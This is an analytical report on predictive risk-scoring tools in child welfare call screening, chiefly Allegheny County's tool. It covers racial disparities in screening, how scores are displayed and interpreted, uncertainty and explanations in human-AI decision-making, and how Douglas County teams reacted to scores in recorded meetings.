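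*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* found that the algorithm would have screened in 71 percent of Black children and 51 percent of White children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Staff using the tool had a gap of 9 points. People usually quote these figures, but they are out of date. In April 2022 the county told the researchers that some of their data contained errors and that they had excluded the wrong reports, and it sent them a new dataset. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran the full analysis on the new data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

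| | Original analysis | Corrected analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone: Black / White children screened in | 71.0% / 51.0% | 67.9% / 50.0% |
| Gap | 20 points | 17.9 points |
| Staff with the tool: Black / White | 61.8% / 52.8% | 50.2% / 43.1% |
| Gap | 9 points | 7.1 points |
| Staff before the tool: Black / White | 52.5% / 41.2% | 50.5% / 42.7% |
| Gap | 11.3 points | 7.8 points |
| "Accuracy" of the algorithm alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |
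| "Accuracy" of staff with the tool | 46.5% | 50.4% |

The main result still holds on the corrected data, with a gap in staff decisions less than half as large as the algorithm's. The gap was 7.8 points before the tool was introduced and 7.1 afterwards, so the result does not mean that the tool created a gap of 18 points which staff then reduced. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that staff may have corrected the tool's recommendations, or may mostly have gone on deciding as they had before.

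The size of the algorithm's gap also depends on the cut-off. On the corrected data, a cut-off of 15 no longer matches the real workload, because it would send investigators to about 59 percent of the Black and White children, while staff sent them to about 47 percent. In the original analysis, that cut-off also gave nearly the widest gap of any from 10 to 20. Screening in only children with the mandatory flag, a much stricter rule, would leave a gap of 11.7 points on the corrected data (32.5 percent against 20.8 percent). That is still wider than the staff's gap, so the direction of the result seems reliable, though the exact figure of 17.9 points does not.

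Staff did not get there by simply favouring one group. In the original data, they screened out 22.3 percent of all Black children against the algorithm's recommendation, and 17.6 percent of White children. They screened in 13.1 percent of Black children whom the algorithm would have left out, and 19.5 percent of White children. (The paper prints 29.5 for the last figure, but its own totals give 19.5.)

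The interviews suggest how screeners narrowed the racial gap. Nine of the 13 staff thought the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public agencies, and too low if they had little. Black families have more such contact on average, so a screener who discounts it will narrow the gap even without thinking about race. One supervisor called the smaller gap "not the intention, just the outcome". Five screeners did consider race, because they believed that people report Black families more readily, sometimes over trivial things.

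A smaller racial gap in screen-in rates is not necessarily fairer. If children in one group are in danger more often, equal rates would leave some of them without help. Cheng and colleagues could not determine how much of the gap that staff avoided would have been justified without knowing which children needed an investigation.

### Why accuracy is hard to score

In the original analysis, the algorithm was 4.5 points more accurate than staff. On the corrected data, staff were 2 points more accurate, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer say that either is better. The result is so fragile partly because of how they scored decisions.

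They counted a decision to screen in as correct if the agency removed the child within two years or somebody reported the child again within two months. They counted a decision to screen out as correct if neither happened. By this measure, if staff investigate a family, find an empty fridge and arrange help, and the child then stays safely at home with no further report, the decision to screen in counts as a mistake.

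Evaluating the algorithm poses a different problem, because nobody carried out its decisions. If it would have investigated a family that staff screened out, the researchers could observe only what happened without an investigation. The lack of an investigation made a removal less likely, since the agency usually discovers grounds for removal by investigating, and probably made another report more likely. When the algorithm and staff disagreed, the researchers therefore judged the algorithm by outcomes that followed the opposite decision.

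Whoever investigates less also does better on this measure if most children have neither outcome, as seems likely. This may largely explain why the ranking flipped, because the staff's screen-in rate is about 11 points lower in the corrected data than in the original, while the algorithm's is only two or three points lower.

The model should predict removals better than staff do, because its developers built it for that. But staff told the researchers that they look for immediate danger, such as whether there is food in the house, whether a parent is on drugs, or whether the child is alone. Since they were not trying to predict removals, even a clear advantage for the model at that task would not show that it made better decisions. For the child in juvenile custody, a 20 may well have been the right forecast, and the screener may still have been right not to send anyone.

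Several staff also objected to removal as a measure of harm. They said children often enter foster care because of conflict with their parents rather than abuse, and one pointed out that an investigation itself raises the chance of removal. They had similar doubts about predicting another report, and the developers dropped that outcome in 2018.

The developers chose a two-year horizon to make staff consider long-term risk as well as the immediate allegation. Cheng and colleagues cite research by the developers in which children with high scores on the second version had more hospital stays for injuries, which is evidence that the score reflects more than the agency's own habits. Some staff accepted the idea of a long-term forecast but did not know how to combine it with what they had heard on the phone. They used the score mainly when they were unsure, and one said they followed it more when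 in a hurry. They found scores from 10 to 14 the least useful, although these often came with the cases where they most wanted a second opinion.

### Whether the tool narrowed the gap

The simulation compares staff with the algorithm acting alone, but nobody used it that way. It is more useful for the county to know whether giving staff the score changed how they treated Black and White families. Two before-and-after studies, both with ties to the county, address this question.

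In 2016 the county held a competition for an evaluation contract and awarded it to Stanford University, where Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert led the work with Lea Prince. They compared about 31,000 children reported in the 19 months before the launch with about 34,000 reported between December 2016 and May 2018. They looked for changes in monthly levels and trends, adjusting for differences between the families.

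After the county introduced the score, a larger share of the children whom staff screened in turned out to need services or were reported again within two months. The evaluators called this a moderate improvement. Among children screened out, re-referrals rose slightly, mainly at ages four to six, probably because the county had stopped requiring home visits for that age group. The evaluators found no improvement in consistency between screeners, but with only 11 screeners, they could have detected only a large improvement.

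The Allegheny County Department of Human Services announced that the tool had reduced racial disparities in the rate at which investigators opened cases, mostly because they opened more cases for White children. The county also quotes the evaluators' more cautious conclusion that there were "no large or consistent differences" between racial groups in the main outcomes. The study's whole post-launch period fell within the 30 months of the scoring fault, so the tool it evaluated was often displaying the wrong score.

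Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, find a clearer effect. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool under contract, still work with the county on other projects, and have interests in a data analytics consultancy. They disclose all this in the paper. The study covers 79,725 reports from January 2010 to September 2019 on which staff had a choice. The basic calculation is a difference between two changes in screen-in rates:

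change in gap = (Black after − Black before) − (White after − White before)

Before the tool launched, staff screened in reports involving Black children at a rate 10.9 percentage points higher than reports involving only White children or White children and children of other races. After the launch, this gap shrank by 3.3 points, or 31 percent. Among reports with similar scores and circumstances, the gap had been 6.4 points and shrank by 3.1. The largest change was among reports with scores of 18 to 20, where the gap fell by 6 points, or about 65 percent.

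The researchers also studied removals within three months. For this outcome, they could use a comparison group of reports alleging abuse that the law requires the county to investigate whatever the score. Relative to this group, the gap in removals for the other reports fell by roughly half, or 1.7 points. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from a fall of about 3.5 points to no change.

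This is consistent with the simulation. Before the launch, staff investigated Black families with high scores more often than White families with high scores. A flag that makes investigation the default for both can lead staff to investigate more of the White families they used to screen out. But because more Black children have high scores, screening in everyone above a cut-off would produce a wider gap overall.

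Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that decisions improved for both groups. Screened-out reports that were followed by a removal within six months fell from 1.50 to 1.17 percent of reports for White children and from 3.02 to 2.70 percent for Black children. Investigations that confirmed no allegation also fell, from 21.7 to 17.8 percent of reports for White children and from 24.8 to 20.2 percent for Black children. At the highest scores, however, staff investigated more families from which the agency then removed no children. Whether that is a drawback depends on whether those families got useful help.

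The flag may explain less of the change than the paper claims. Rittenhouse and colleagues write that the fault affected only a small fraction of reports, but De-Arteaga and colleagues found that most scores up to the end of 2017 were wrong and most of the flags were missing. That makes the flag an odd explanation for a change that began in 2016. Rittenhouse and colleagues also write that they know of no other changes to screening tied to the launch, but the county lists two: new rules on home visits, and a larger role for screeners in recommending decisions. The comparison group does not rule these out as explanations, because it consists of reports that the county had to investigate anyway, which neither change affected.

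The tool's estimated effect on the racial gap also depends on which earlier period is used for comparison. The Stanford evaluators found that screen-in rates were falling before the launch, faster for Black children, and that the decline largely stopped after it. On that evidence, the gap might have kept narrowing without the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues use a longer history and see no consistent earlier trend, but they note that the gap was unusually small just before the launch. In their yearly figures, the gap narrows in 2016 and then partly widens again, except at the highest scores, where it stays smaller.

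Based on these studies, the tool is unlikely to have widened the gap between Black and White families and may have narrowed it modestly, mostly at high scores. In a 2024 review of research, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services makes the stronger claim that the tool is reducing disparities. It cites an early draft of the Rittenhouse study in which the gap among the highest-risk reports fell by 83 percent, compared with 65 percent in the published version.

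### The tool in 2026, and the families it scores

The county still uses the tool. Its third version dates from 2019 and is the most recent, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues, who last revised their paper in May 2026.

The mandatory flag is now called the high-risk protocol. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, it applied in 2024 to scores of 18 to 20 if at least one child in the household was under 16. A low-risk protocol applied to scores of 1 to 12 if every child was at least seven. Under both protocols, the screen shows the protocol's name instead of a number, and the software selects the matching decision by default. Staff can override either default, but they need a supervisor's explicit approval only to screen out a high-risk report.

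Families have no part in this process. A screener runs the tool and a supervisor decides whether to investigate, usually before anyone from the agency has contacted the parents. An investigator who does visit has not seen the score and cannot tell the family what it was. Neither the county nor Rittenhouse and colleagues describe any step at which parents receive their score or can contest it. A parent could quickly have explained that the father on the file was in jail and never saw the child, but by the time anyone asks, the score has already informed the supervisor's decision.

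The county's review also describes seven discussion groups in which 35 people, including parents, lawyers and social workers, talked about such models. Most of their views were negative. They feared more surveillance by an agency they saw as punitive, and expected the models to repeat existing racism. They wanted affected families to have more say in whether and how agencies use the models, and some would have preferred to give the money to families. The county replied that many of these concerns did not appear justified, and that nobody had shown the participants the evidence on racial gaps. That evidence addresses one of their objections, but it does not help a family find out that its record is wrong.

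## What the screen shows and what it leaves out

In Allegheny County, the model estimates a probability for each child, but screeners see one whole number or a short label for the whole household, and little else. Parents never see their family's score. Two Colorado counties show staff more information, including the probability, but teams did not necessarily discuss it.

### Three displays

Allegheny's score appears on a coloured bar that the county calls a thermometer, which runs from 1 on the left to 20 on the right. In an early evaluation, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), 38 percent of staff had no opinion of the thermometer, and 70 percent of the rest found it of limited or no help. One staff member wanted the score itself to be easier to see.

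On many reports, a high-risk or low-risk protocol label has since replaced the number. A screener who sees the low-risk label knows only that the family's highest score was from 1 to 12, and families within that range can be quite different. In the developers' test of the model's first version, the agency had removed from their homes 2 percent of children in the lowest-scoring quarter and 6 percent of those in the next 44 percent, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services.

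Douglas County's screen has a dial on the left that shows the score and its place on the scale. A chart next to it shows the predicted removal rate at every score, so staff can compare this child's rate with the rates at other scores.

The third screen comes from Larimer County, also in Colorado, where Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial. In their example, the household's highest score, 17, is at the top left. A list on the right shows the three children's scores of 16, 15 and 17, and a chart at the bottom left shows removal rates. Staff knew that the rates did not rise evenly with the score, but Grimon and Mills report that teams seem to have discussed only the score from 1 to 20 and never the probability.

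### From a probability to a score

In Larimer County, a child with a score of 1 had a less than 0.5 percent chance of removal within two years. The chance was 14 percent at a score of 15 and 48 percent at 20. It therefore rises by about 14 percentage points between scores of 1 and 15, and by 34 points between 15 and 20. A team would misread the scale if it treated the move from 10 to 15 as equal to the move from 15 to 20.

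Even at the top score, the model predicts that more than half of the children will stay at home (52 out of 100 in this county and 65 out of 100 in Douglas County). Allegheny also removes fewer than half of the children who score 20, according to *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), an audit by Gerchick and colleagues for the American Civil Liberties Union. Someone who sees 20 out of 20 could easily assume that removal is closer to certain.

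A percentage on its own can mislead in the other direction, because 14 percent sounds low but is several times the average for a reported child. An agency that can investigate only some families needs to know which ones rank highest, and the score shows this well, although Chouldechova and colleagues, who studied the Allegheny model, called the choice to divide the ranking into 20 groups "not a principled decision". The probability matters more when a team is deciding whether a family's risk justifies a visit at all.

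A rank also depends on the comparison group. Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues (2019), in *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County*, set the cut-offs using records from the whole Denver area. Families in Douglas County are richer and typically at lower risk, so they get more of the low scores, and a score of 20 there does not correspond to the top twentieth of local children. In 2021, Allegheny was still ranking children against reports from 2010 to 2014.

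The data behind a score can also change. Allegheny's second model, which replaced the first in December 2018, dropped records of public benefits and added birth records, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). An 18 from November 2018 looks the same as an 18 from January 2019, even though they were calculated from different data.

Douglas County's percentages are also conditional, because the model estimates the chance that the agency will remove a child if staff screen the report in. It doesn't estimate what will happen if they close the report, and a team choosing between the two would want both estimates.

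### One score for a whole household

All three counties show the highest score in the household most prominently. This changes what a high score means, because a family with more children has more chances to get one.

Each score covers a twentieth of children, so a single child has a 3 in 20, or 15 percent, chance of scoring 18 or more. If siblings' scores were independent, the chance that at least one of n children scores 18 or more would be:

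1 − 0.85ⁿ

The figure is 28 percent for two children and 39 percent for three. The average score on the screen would rise from 10.5 for an only child to 15.5 for a family with three children, even though no child was at greater risk.

Real scores inflate less because siblings share most of the information the model uses, including their parents, earlier reports and often their address. If three siblings always had identical scores, the chance that at least one reached 18 would stay at 15 percent. Grimon and Mills say that siblings' scores are usually highly correlated, so real families fall between these extremes. If the underlying risks followed a bell curve with a correlation of 0.8 between siblings, for example, at least one of three children would reach 18 about 25 percent of the time.

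Allegheny's old records suggest that taking the highest score inflates the result somewhat, but less than it would if the scores were independent. The developers calculated the score that the first version would have displayed for each report from 2010 to early 2016, and the yearly averages ranged from 13.0 to 13.5. The higher of two independent scores would average 13.8, and the first version compared at least two scores even for an only child, because it had two models.

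A good argument for using the highest score is that staff decide whether to visit a household, and one child in serious danger is enough reason to go. The agency is also more likely to remove at least one child from a family with three children than from a smaller one. But the developers set the scale for individual children, so a household score of 20 does not put the family in the top twentieth of families, and the percentage that goes with it is the chance of removal for one child.

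The highest score may also belong to a child the caller was not worried about. The ACLU gives the example of a report on three children aged 5, 10 and 15, with scores of 5, 10 and 18. The five-year-old is the alleged victim, but the screener sees only the high-risk label and cannot tell that it came from the 15-year-old's score. That score is still relevant, because Allegheny required staff to consider every child on a report long before it had the tool.

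To find out how much such choices matter, the ACLU obtained the county's data and the weights of the model in use in July 2021. It scored old reports and then combined the scores in several ways. When every child kept their own score, similar shares of Black and non-Black families received most scores, except at 1 and 20. Under the household protocols, 33 percent of Black households got the high-risk label, against 20 percent of the others. (Following the county's practice, a household counted as Black if the records listed at least one person on the report as Black.)

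Black households had higher average scores than other households of the same size, so family size does not explain the gap. But the gap was wider on reports that named many people. When a report named five or more people, the tool would have recommended investigating 47.4 percent of Black households and 30 percent of other households.

The ACLU also found that the tool often performed best when measured child by child, as its developers measured it. It sometimes had a lower AUC and more false alarms when measured by household, which is how screeners use it. An agency that checks only the published accuracy figures is therefore checking something slightly different from what its staff see.

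The audit shows that a decision about how to present the results changes which families a county investigates by default. It does not show which display would be fairest, because the removals in the data are not enough to determine how much of the gap in labels reflects real danger. The ACLU asked the county for comment twice before publication and received none.

### What could be uncertain about a score

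None of the three screens shows a margin of error. Adding one would be harder than it sounds, because people can be uncertain about a score in at least four ways, and a display that addresses one kind of uncertainty may be useless for another.

The most basic uncertainty is about the outcome. Even if an estimate of 48 percent is exactly right, nobody knows whether a particular child will be among the 48 or the 52. Readers can see this uncertainty in a plain percentage but not in a score from 1 to 20.

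The score is also uncertain because a slightly different model might have been just as accurate but scored the family differently. When the ACLU retrained Allegheny's model without juvenile probation records, its AUC fell only from 0.739 to 0.737, but the share of families with such a record who got the high-risk label fell by more than 10 percent. The auditors also found people whose data differed only in whether the alleged perpetrator had a behavioural health record, and scores were up to three points higher with the record. The screen could show this kind of uncertainty as a range, such as "15 to 18, depending on the model".

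Developers would have to choose the range carefully, because the easiest one to calculate is misleadingly narrow. Douglas County's model had 66,716 test records, or roughly 3,300 for each score. With that many, the sampling error around a removal rate of 35 percent is less than two percentage points either way. A screen showing "33 to 37 percent" would be accurate about the average for all children with that score, but it would make the forecast for any one child look far more precise than it is. Allegheny's published AUC of 0.76, with an interval from 0.75 to 0.77, is also a group-level measure, of how well the model ranked about 13,000 records.

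Uncertainty about the data has to be shown differently. A model cannot take account of treatment at a private clinic or services in another county if the agency has no record of them. One Allegheny screener recalled a child with serious behavioural health problems whose services had all been in a different county. The score was low, but staff had to screen the report in. A range would not have helped, because it would have been just as narrow with the incomplete file. A written warning would have been more useful, such as "this child moved here last year, and earlier records may be missing". The software can give such a warning only if its data contain some sign of the gap. The false zeros in Allegheny's first version gave no such sign, because they looked the same as true zeros for families with no history.

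In extreme cases the tool could show no score. That would have been better than the 0 that Allegheny's tool at first displayed for newborns with no county records, which a hurried screener might have taken for the lowest possible risk. But withholding scores from all children with no family history in child welfare would leave 29 percent of children in Larimer County without a score. Staff might also take a missing score as a sign of safety.

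Last, staff may not know whether the model predicts the right thing. The model's calculations can't measure this uncertainty, since they take removal as the correct outcome to predict. Clear wording can help a little, because "chance of removal from home within two years" is harder to misread than "risk". Staff also need a reminder on the screen that neither Colorado model uses the current allegation. They had to remember this from their training.

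The developers checked their scores against other kinds of harm. In Allegheny, 3.14 percent of children who had ever scored 20 for placement went to hospital after a physical assault, against 0.18 percent of those who never scored above 1. The rates for accidental falls were much closer, at 5.25 and 3.79 percent.

Around Denver, children who had scored 17 or more were 3.9 times as likely as other children to have a later case involving a death or near-death. The ratio was 5.63 for Hispanic children and 1.40 for Black children. These events are rare and the differences between groups could be due to chance, but Vaithianathan and colleagues still suggested telling call screeners about the differences. A warning on the screen would be one way to do this.

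### Adding confidence figures and explanations

An agency might show a confidence figure or a list of reasons with each score to help staff follow good scores and question bad ones, but this could instead make staff more willing to follow every score. Ordinary measures of accuracy do not distinguish between these two effects.

In a hypothetical case, a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right. A reviewer follows 80 percent of the right ones and half of the wrong ones, making 77 correct decisions. The agency then adds explanations, and the reviewer follows 90 percent of the right recommendations and 67 percent of the wrong ones, making about 84 correct decisions. Accuracy rises only because the reviewer defers more to a system that is usually right. The reviewer has become a worse check on the system, catching a third of its mistakes instead of half.

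*Signal detection theory*, a method from psychology that *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies to AI assistance, can tell these effects apart. Let H be the share of right recommendations that a reviewer follows and F the share of wrong ones. Z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. Then:

sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion: c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Sensitivity is the reviewer's ability to tell good advice from bad. The criterion reflects how ready the reviewer is to follow any advice, and a lower value means greater readiness. In the example, sensitivity stays at 0.84 while the criterion falls from −0.42 to −0.86, so the reviewer becomes more willing to follow advice but no better at judging it. A simpler safeguard is to count corrective overrides separately from harmful ones, as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) does.

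Recent results for explanations are mixed. In an experiment with about 200 people, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared an AI adviser that explained why it was uncertain, one that explained its verdict, and one that gave no explanation. The explanations made no measurable difference to people's confidence in their decisions, which averaged 5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 respectively on a scale from 1 to 7, or to how much people said they relied on the AI.

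People were more confident when the AI's certainty was high (about 5.9) than when it was low (about 5.6), and slightly more confident when its advice was correct. These differences are small, and people can feel less sure without catching a mistake.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found a more encouraging result among people who answered questions together with an AI. Explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching between answers by 12 percent. The AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched. This fits the case of the scoring fault in Allegheny, where screeners could check the scores against the files. Unlike "87 percent confident," an explanation such as "four earlier reports, the last in March" gives a screener something to look up.

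*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments by Zhang and colleagues, people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones but did not make better decisions. The cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for the people, so knowing when to doubt its recommendations helped them little.

In another of these experiments, explanations made people more likely to accept recommendations but brought no improvement over a confidence figure alone. Hedged wording made people accept less of the advice without making them more accurate. Both changes affected reliance on the advice whether it was right or wrong. In the worst cases, explanations led people to follow outputs with large errors that they might otherwise have noticed.

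Rechkemmer and Yin found that an AI's observed accuracy had more effect than its stated confidence on whether people accepted its predictions. That is a problem for child welfare, where screeners seldom find out how a case ended. These experiments also used tasks whose answers researchers could check, so the results may not carry over to a score that nobody can check for years.

### What call screeners asked for

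For *Why Do I Care What's Similar*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) took ten ideas for a better display to Allegheny's hotline office. They interviewed 12 screeners and supervisors on two visits and showed them sketches of seven of the ideas, though not everyone saw every idea.

| Idea | Staff who expected it to help |
|---|---|
| Let workers add or remove facts and see the score change | 8 of 8 |
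| Point out factors the worker may have missed | 6 of 7 |
| List what the tool did and did not consider | 6 of 8 |
| Show what happened in similar past cases | 6 of 9 |
| Give workers feedback on their own past decisions | 4 of 6 |

The most popular idea would let screeners exclude a dead relative or a decade-old jail record from the calculation. It would also make it easy for them to get the score they wanted. Staff saw this risk and suggested showing supervisors both the original and adjusted scores, with a written reason for the change.

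One sketch laid a probability curve over the score. A few people thought a wide curve would make them read the file more closely. Others said they would use only the curve's peak, and one expected to be "even more confused". They preferred a warning that a case was unusual, with reasons such as "no perpetrator listed". One supervisor saw no use for the warning either, because anyone who read the report would notice what was unusual.

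Staff seemed to want help with uncertainty about the data, which they deal with every day, more than with statistical uncertainty. All five people the researchers asked also felt that the tool predicted a different kind of risk from the more immediate one they were judging.

The strongest objection was to past cases. One supervisor said, "It's not this case," and the paper takes its title from the same reply. A better screen would not remove this objection, because it applies to statistical prediction itself, where any risk score depends on what happened to similar families.

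Kawakami and colleagues did not build working versions or test whether any of the ideas improved decisions. Their counts show what a dozen experienced people in one office thought would help. These opinions justify trying the ideas but not installing them yet, because explanations have often failed to help in experiments.

### Asking for a judgement first

Another approach is to keep the display the same but change when reviewers see it. If they record their own judgment before seeing the algorithm's output, they have to look at the case themselves, and any later change of mind is on record.

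*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with visual puzzles. Participants gave their own answer and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5 before seeing the AI's answer. Those with the lowest confidence adopted the AI's answer 81.8 percent of the time, and those with the highest did so 35.9 percent of the time. Each one-point increase in confidence lowered the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 42 percent (95 percent interval from 25 to 55).

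People thus used the advice mainly when they felt they needed it, as Allegheny's screeners said they did. This is sensible if confident people are usually right, but otherwise it leaves their mistakes uncorrected. The researchers had not planned to look for this pattern, and because all participants answered before seeing the advice, the study cannot show that answering first is better than seeing the advice at once.

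Other studies did find a benefit from making people think before they accept advice. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that designs that made people engage with an explanation before deciding reduced over-reliance. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on diabetes prediction in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and made decisions more accurate. The reflection may explain the improvement, since explanations alone often do not have these effects.

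Some child welfare agencies already have staff consider a case before they see the algorithm's score. Allegheny's screeners rate a family's risk before they run the tool. In Larimer County, teams heard the full allegation, then saw the score, then discussed what to do.

About three months before Douglas County introduced the tool, its caseworkers and managers held mock meetings on recent calls. They made a decision, saw the score, discussed whether to change their minds, and then learned what had happened to the family. Staff agreed that the scores made them think more about a family's history, but some worried that a team shown a high score at the start would screen the report in without further thought. However, an early score could save time and might stop a team from settling on its first impression of the call.

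The county therefore ran a four-week trial in which teams first got the score at the start of the meeting, and later only after they had discussed the case and reached a preliminary decision. It chose the second arrangement based on what staff said about the two. Vaithianathan and colleagues report no comparison of the decisions that teams made under each. One drawback of the chosen arrangement is that the team has already agreed on an answer when the score appears, so somebody has to reopen the discussion for the score to matter.

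## Douglas County, Colorado: what teams said when they saw a score

Teams in Douglas County saw the score only after they had reached a preliminary decision, so it could change the outcome only if somebody reopened the discussion. Eiermann and colleagues studied recordings of these meetings and found that people almost never did. Teams accepted scores that matched their decision, paid little attention to scores in the middle of the scale, and usually found a reason to set aside the others.

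### How the researchers studied the meetings

Douglas County is a wealthy, fast-growing suburb of Denver. Each morning, two or three teams, each with at least one supervisor and two caseworkers, met to review the previous day's reports. In February 2019 the county introduced the tool in a year-long trial that randomly assigned teams to work with or without the scores, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*.

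The county also filmed 52 meetings for the researchers, but 11 of the recordings did not save properly. The other 41 covered 207 reports, about five per meeting. Research assistants transcribed these recordings and marked how long each team spent on the family's history, the new report and the discussion. Senior researchers settled any disagreements about the timings.

The researchers analysed the transcripts using open coding. They grouped similar remarks into themes and revised the themes as they read, rather than starting with a fixed list of categories. They did this twice, independently, and used written notes to resolve differences. This method is good at finding the reasons people give aloud, but less good at finding what actually influenced them.

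Caseworkers knew that researchers would study the recordings, which may have made them more careful than usual. But they chatted freely about their personal interests, so Eiermann and colleagues doubt that they censored themselves much. The recordings also date from soon after the launch, when everyone was new to the tool. Some caseworkers admitted that they had not read the training material, and one could say only that a high score meant "there's a lot of risk factors".

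### Scores that agreed, and scores in the middle

When a score matched the team's decision, caseworkers said it "makes sense" or "sounds about right" and went on to the next report. The researchers found no instance of a team questioning such a score.

Scores in the middle frustrated people. Teams had to screen each report in or out, and a middling score did not favor either choice. One team could not decide whether a complicated report justified an investigation, looked at the score, and saw an 8. "It's like, eh?" said a caseworker. Another called a 12 "a very neutral number", and a third thought such scores were "useless".

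The same screen showed removal rates that could have helped, but caseworkers discussed only the score. A score of 8 meant a less than 5 percent chance of removal, much closer to the risk at a score of 1 than to the 35 percent at a score of 20, though it may look like a halfway mark. Teams could also have agreed on a threshold, such as looking again at any child with more than a 10 percent chance of removal, but the researchers saw no team do this.

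### How teams explained disagreement

Teams often guessed the score before they looked. They expected families with long records to score high, which was reasonable because the model relied heavily on child welfare history. They also expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, but the model did not use those.

Teams talked about the score most when it surprised them, and mainly about what might be wrong with it. Some blamed the model's reliance on a family's history. One team screened out a report with a score of 19 because the family's problems "are from the past" and the agency had already investigated them. In another case, a child had been hurt in a fight with their mother, and a caseworker remarked that the score "would be a 1" without the family's earlier records, because the model did not take the new injury into account.

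Others thought the model gave too much weight to particular facts. When a report mentioned that parents who drank had been sober for two weeks, the team attributed the high score to "the alcohol". This was guesswork, because nobody on the teams knew how the model weighted anything.

Caseworkers also pointed to context that the model lacked. In four cases they defended a decision to screen out by noting that the family already had a social worker or that a parent had been referred to a substance abuse counsellor. In another case, the child was temporarily living with a step-parent, and the earlier allegations concerned a biological parent with whom the child did not stay overnight. That is a good reason to discount a score, because the team knew something specific about the records behind it.

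Some arguments were weaker. A caseworker thought a score of 19 was too high in a suspected neglect case because the child was not malnourished, had soap to wash with, and had made it home from school. These facts may well justify closing the report, but they do not show that the score was too high, because it was a forecast based on the family's past and the model never used facts like these.

### Two changed decisions

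The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision, both from screen out to screen in. In the first, a team had decided to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker brought up the child's cuts again. They might have been scratches, but nobody could rule out abuse. In the second, a team had planned to close a report of sexual abuse because another report on the child was already open. The score was 20, and a caseworker said, "I don't feel comfortable." The team then alerted the colleagues handling the open report and proposed investigating both together.

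Eiermann and colleagues do not say how many of the 207 reports came with a score, or how many scores disagreed with the team, so we cannot calculate a rate from these two cases. They also used a logistic regression to test whether higher scores went with more decisions to screen in, and found no significant association (the coefficient on the score was −0.02, with a standard error of 0.04). But the 95 percent interval is wide, from about −0.10 to 0.06. Over the 19 steps from the lowest score to the highest, this range is consistent with anything from a fall of more than four fifths in the odds of screening in to a threefold rise, so the transcripts are stronger evidence than the regression that scores seldom changed decisions.

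This habit gives some protection against wrong scores. A team that has already read the file and reached a decision is unlikely to investigate a family because a database error raised the score to 19. But the habit also means that accurate scores have little effect. When Vaithianathan and colleagues scored old reports from before the launch, they found that staff had screened out more than 40 percent of the children with a score of 20. Of those children, 27 percent were reported again and removed from home within two years. Staff had screened in 46 percent of the children with a score of 1, and the agency removed 0.3 percent of those it screened in. Some of these decisions were surely right on the law or on the facts of the call, but a second look at the cases with the highest scores would have been worthwhile.

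If a team follows a score only when it matches the team's own view, the score never changes the decision, so it can't correct a mistake. Its only effect may be to make the team more confident. A matching score is also less independent support than the team might think, because it is based on many of the same child welfare records the team has just read.

Such a team would also be unlikely to discover a fault like the one in Allegheny County. If a false zero lowered the score of a family that the team had already decided to screen out, the score would match the decision and nobody would question it. If the score conflicted with the decision, the team could attribute the difference to the model's known limits. A better test appears in the transcripts, where a caseworker said that if a family had lost a child and the score was not high, there was "a problem". This test compares the score with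 a fact in the file, so a mismatch would suggest a fault in the tool.

As a safeguard against careless decisions to screen out, the county planned to have the intake manager and an administrator review high-scoring reports that teams wanted to close. It planned only a periodic look back at low-scoring reports that teams had screened in. One team worried that a supervisor would overturn its decision "because of the score". This kind of pressure pushes teams mainly towards more investigations.

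### The randomised trial

Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman, who all also worked on the transcript study, published the results of the county's trial in 2025 as *Algorithms and Decision-Making*. According to a summary by Eiermann and colleagues, teams that saw scores were slightly more likely to screen in high-risk reports and no less likely to screen out low-risk ones. They call this evidence suggestive and the tool's overall effect unexpectedly modest. The slight increase in screening in high-risk reports is consistent with the transcripts, where both changes led to an investigation.

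The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) adds two findings from an earlier version of the trial paper. Staff relied less on the score when they had better information from other sources, and the tool cut the time spent on each report by about 5 percent, or about 36 seconds for a 12-minute review.

A one-year trial in one county can't easily detect small effects. Two or three teams a day, with about five reports each, would review roughly 3,000 reports in a year. If half of those came with a score and teams normally screened in 65 percent, a standard calculation gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of about 5 percentage points across all reports. For the same chance of detecting a change at a single score, given to a twentieth of the reports, the change would have to exceed 20 points. These rough figures are not the trial's own, and they are optimistic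 because reports reviewed by the same team are not fully independent. If scores changed one or two decisions in every hundred, as the transcripts suggest, the trial would probably have missed the effect.

Two problems could have made the effect harder to find. The tool ran once a day at the close of business, so reports that arrived after 5 p.m. could have no score the next morning. Team membership also changed daily, so a caseworker who learned from the scores which histories were worrying could apply that lesson the next day in a team without scores. This would make the two groups more alike.

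Staff elsewhere have described similar difficulties. *A Case Study of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Agencies* (Farley, Loper and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 26 caseworkers, supervisors and leaders at two unnamed county agencies, seven observations of the tool in use, and 11 focus groups. Staff, and supervisors in particular, valued the score as extra information and as a source of accountability. But they found it hard to use in group discussion and under the conditions of a research study, and they said it often did not fit the allegation or the legal test they had to apply.

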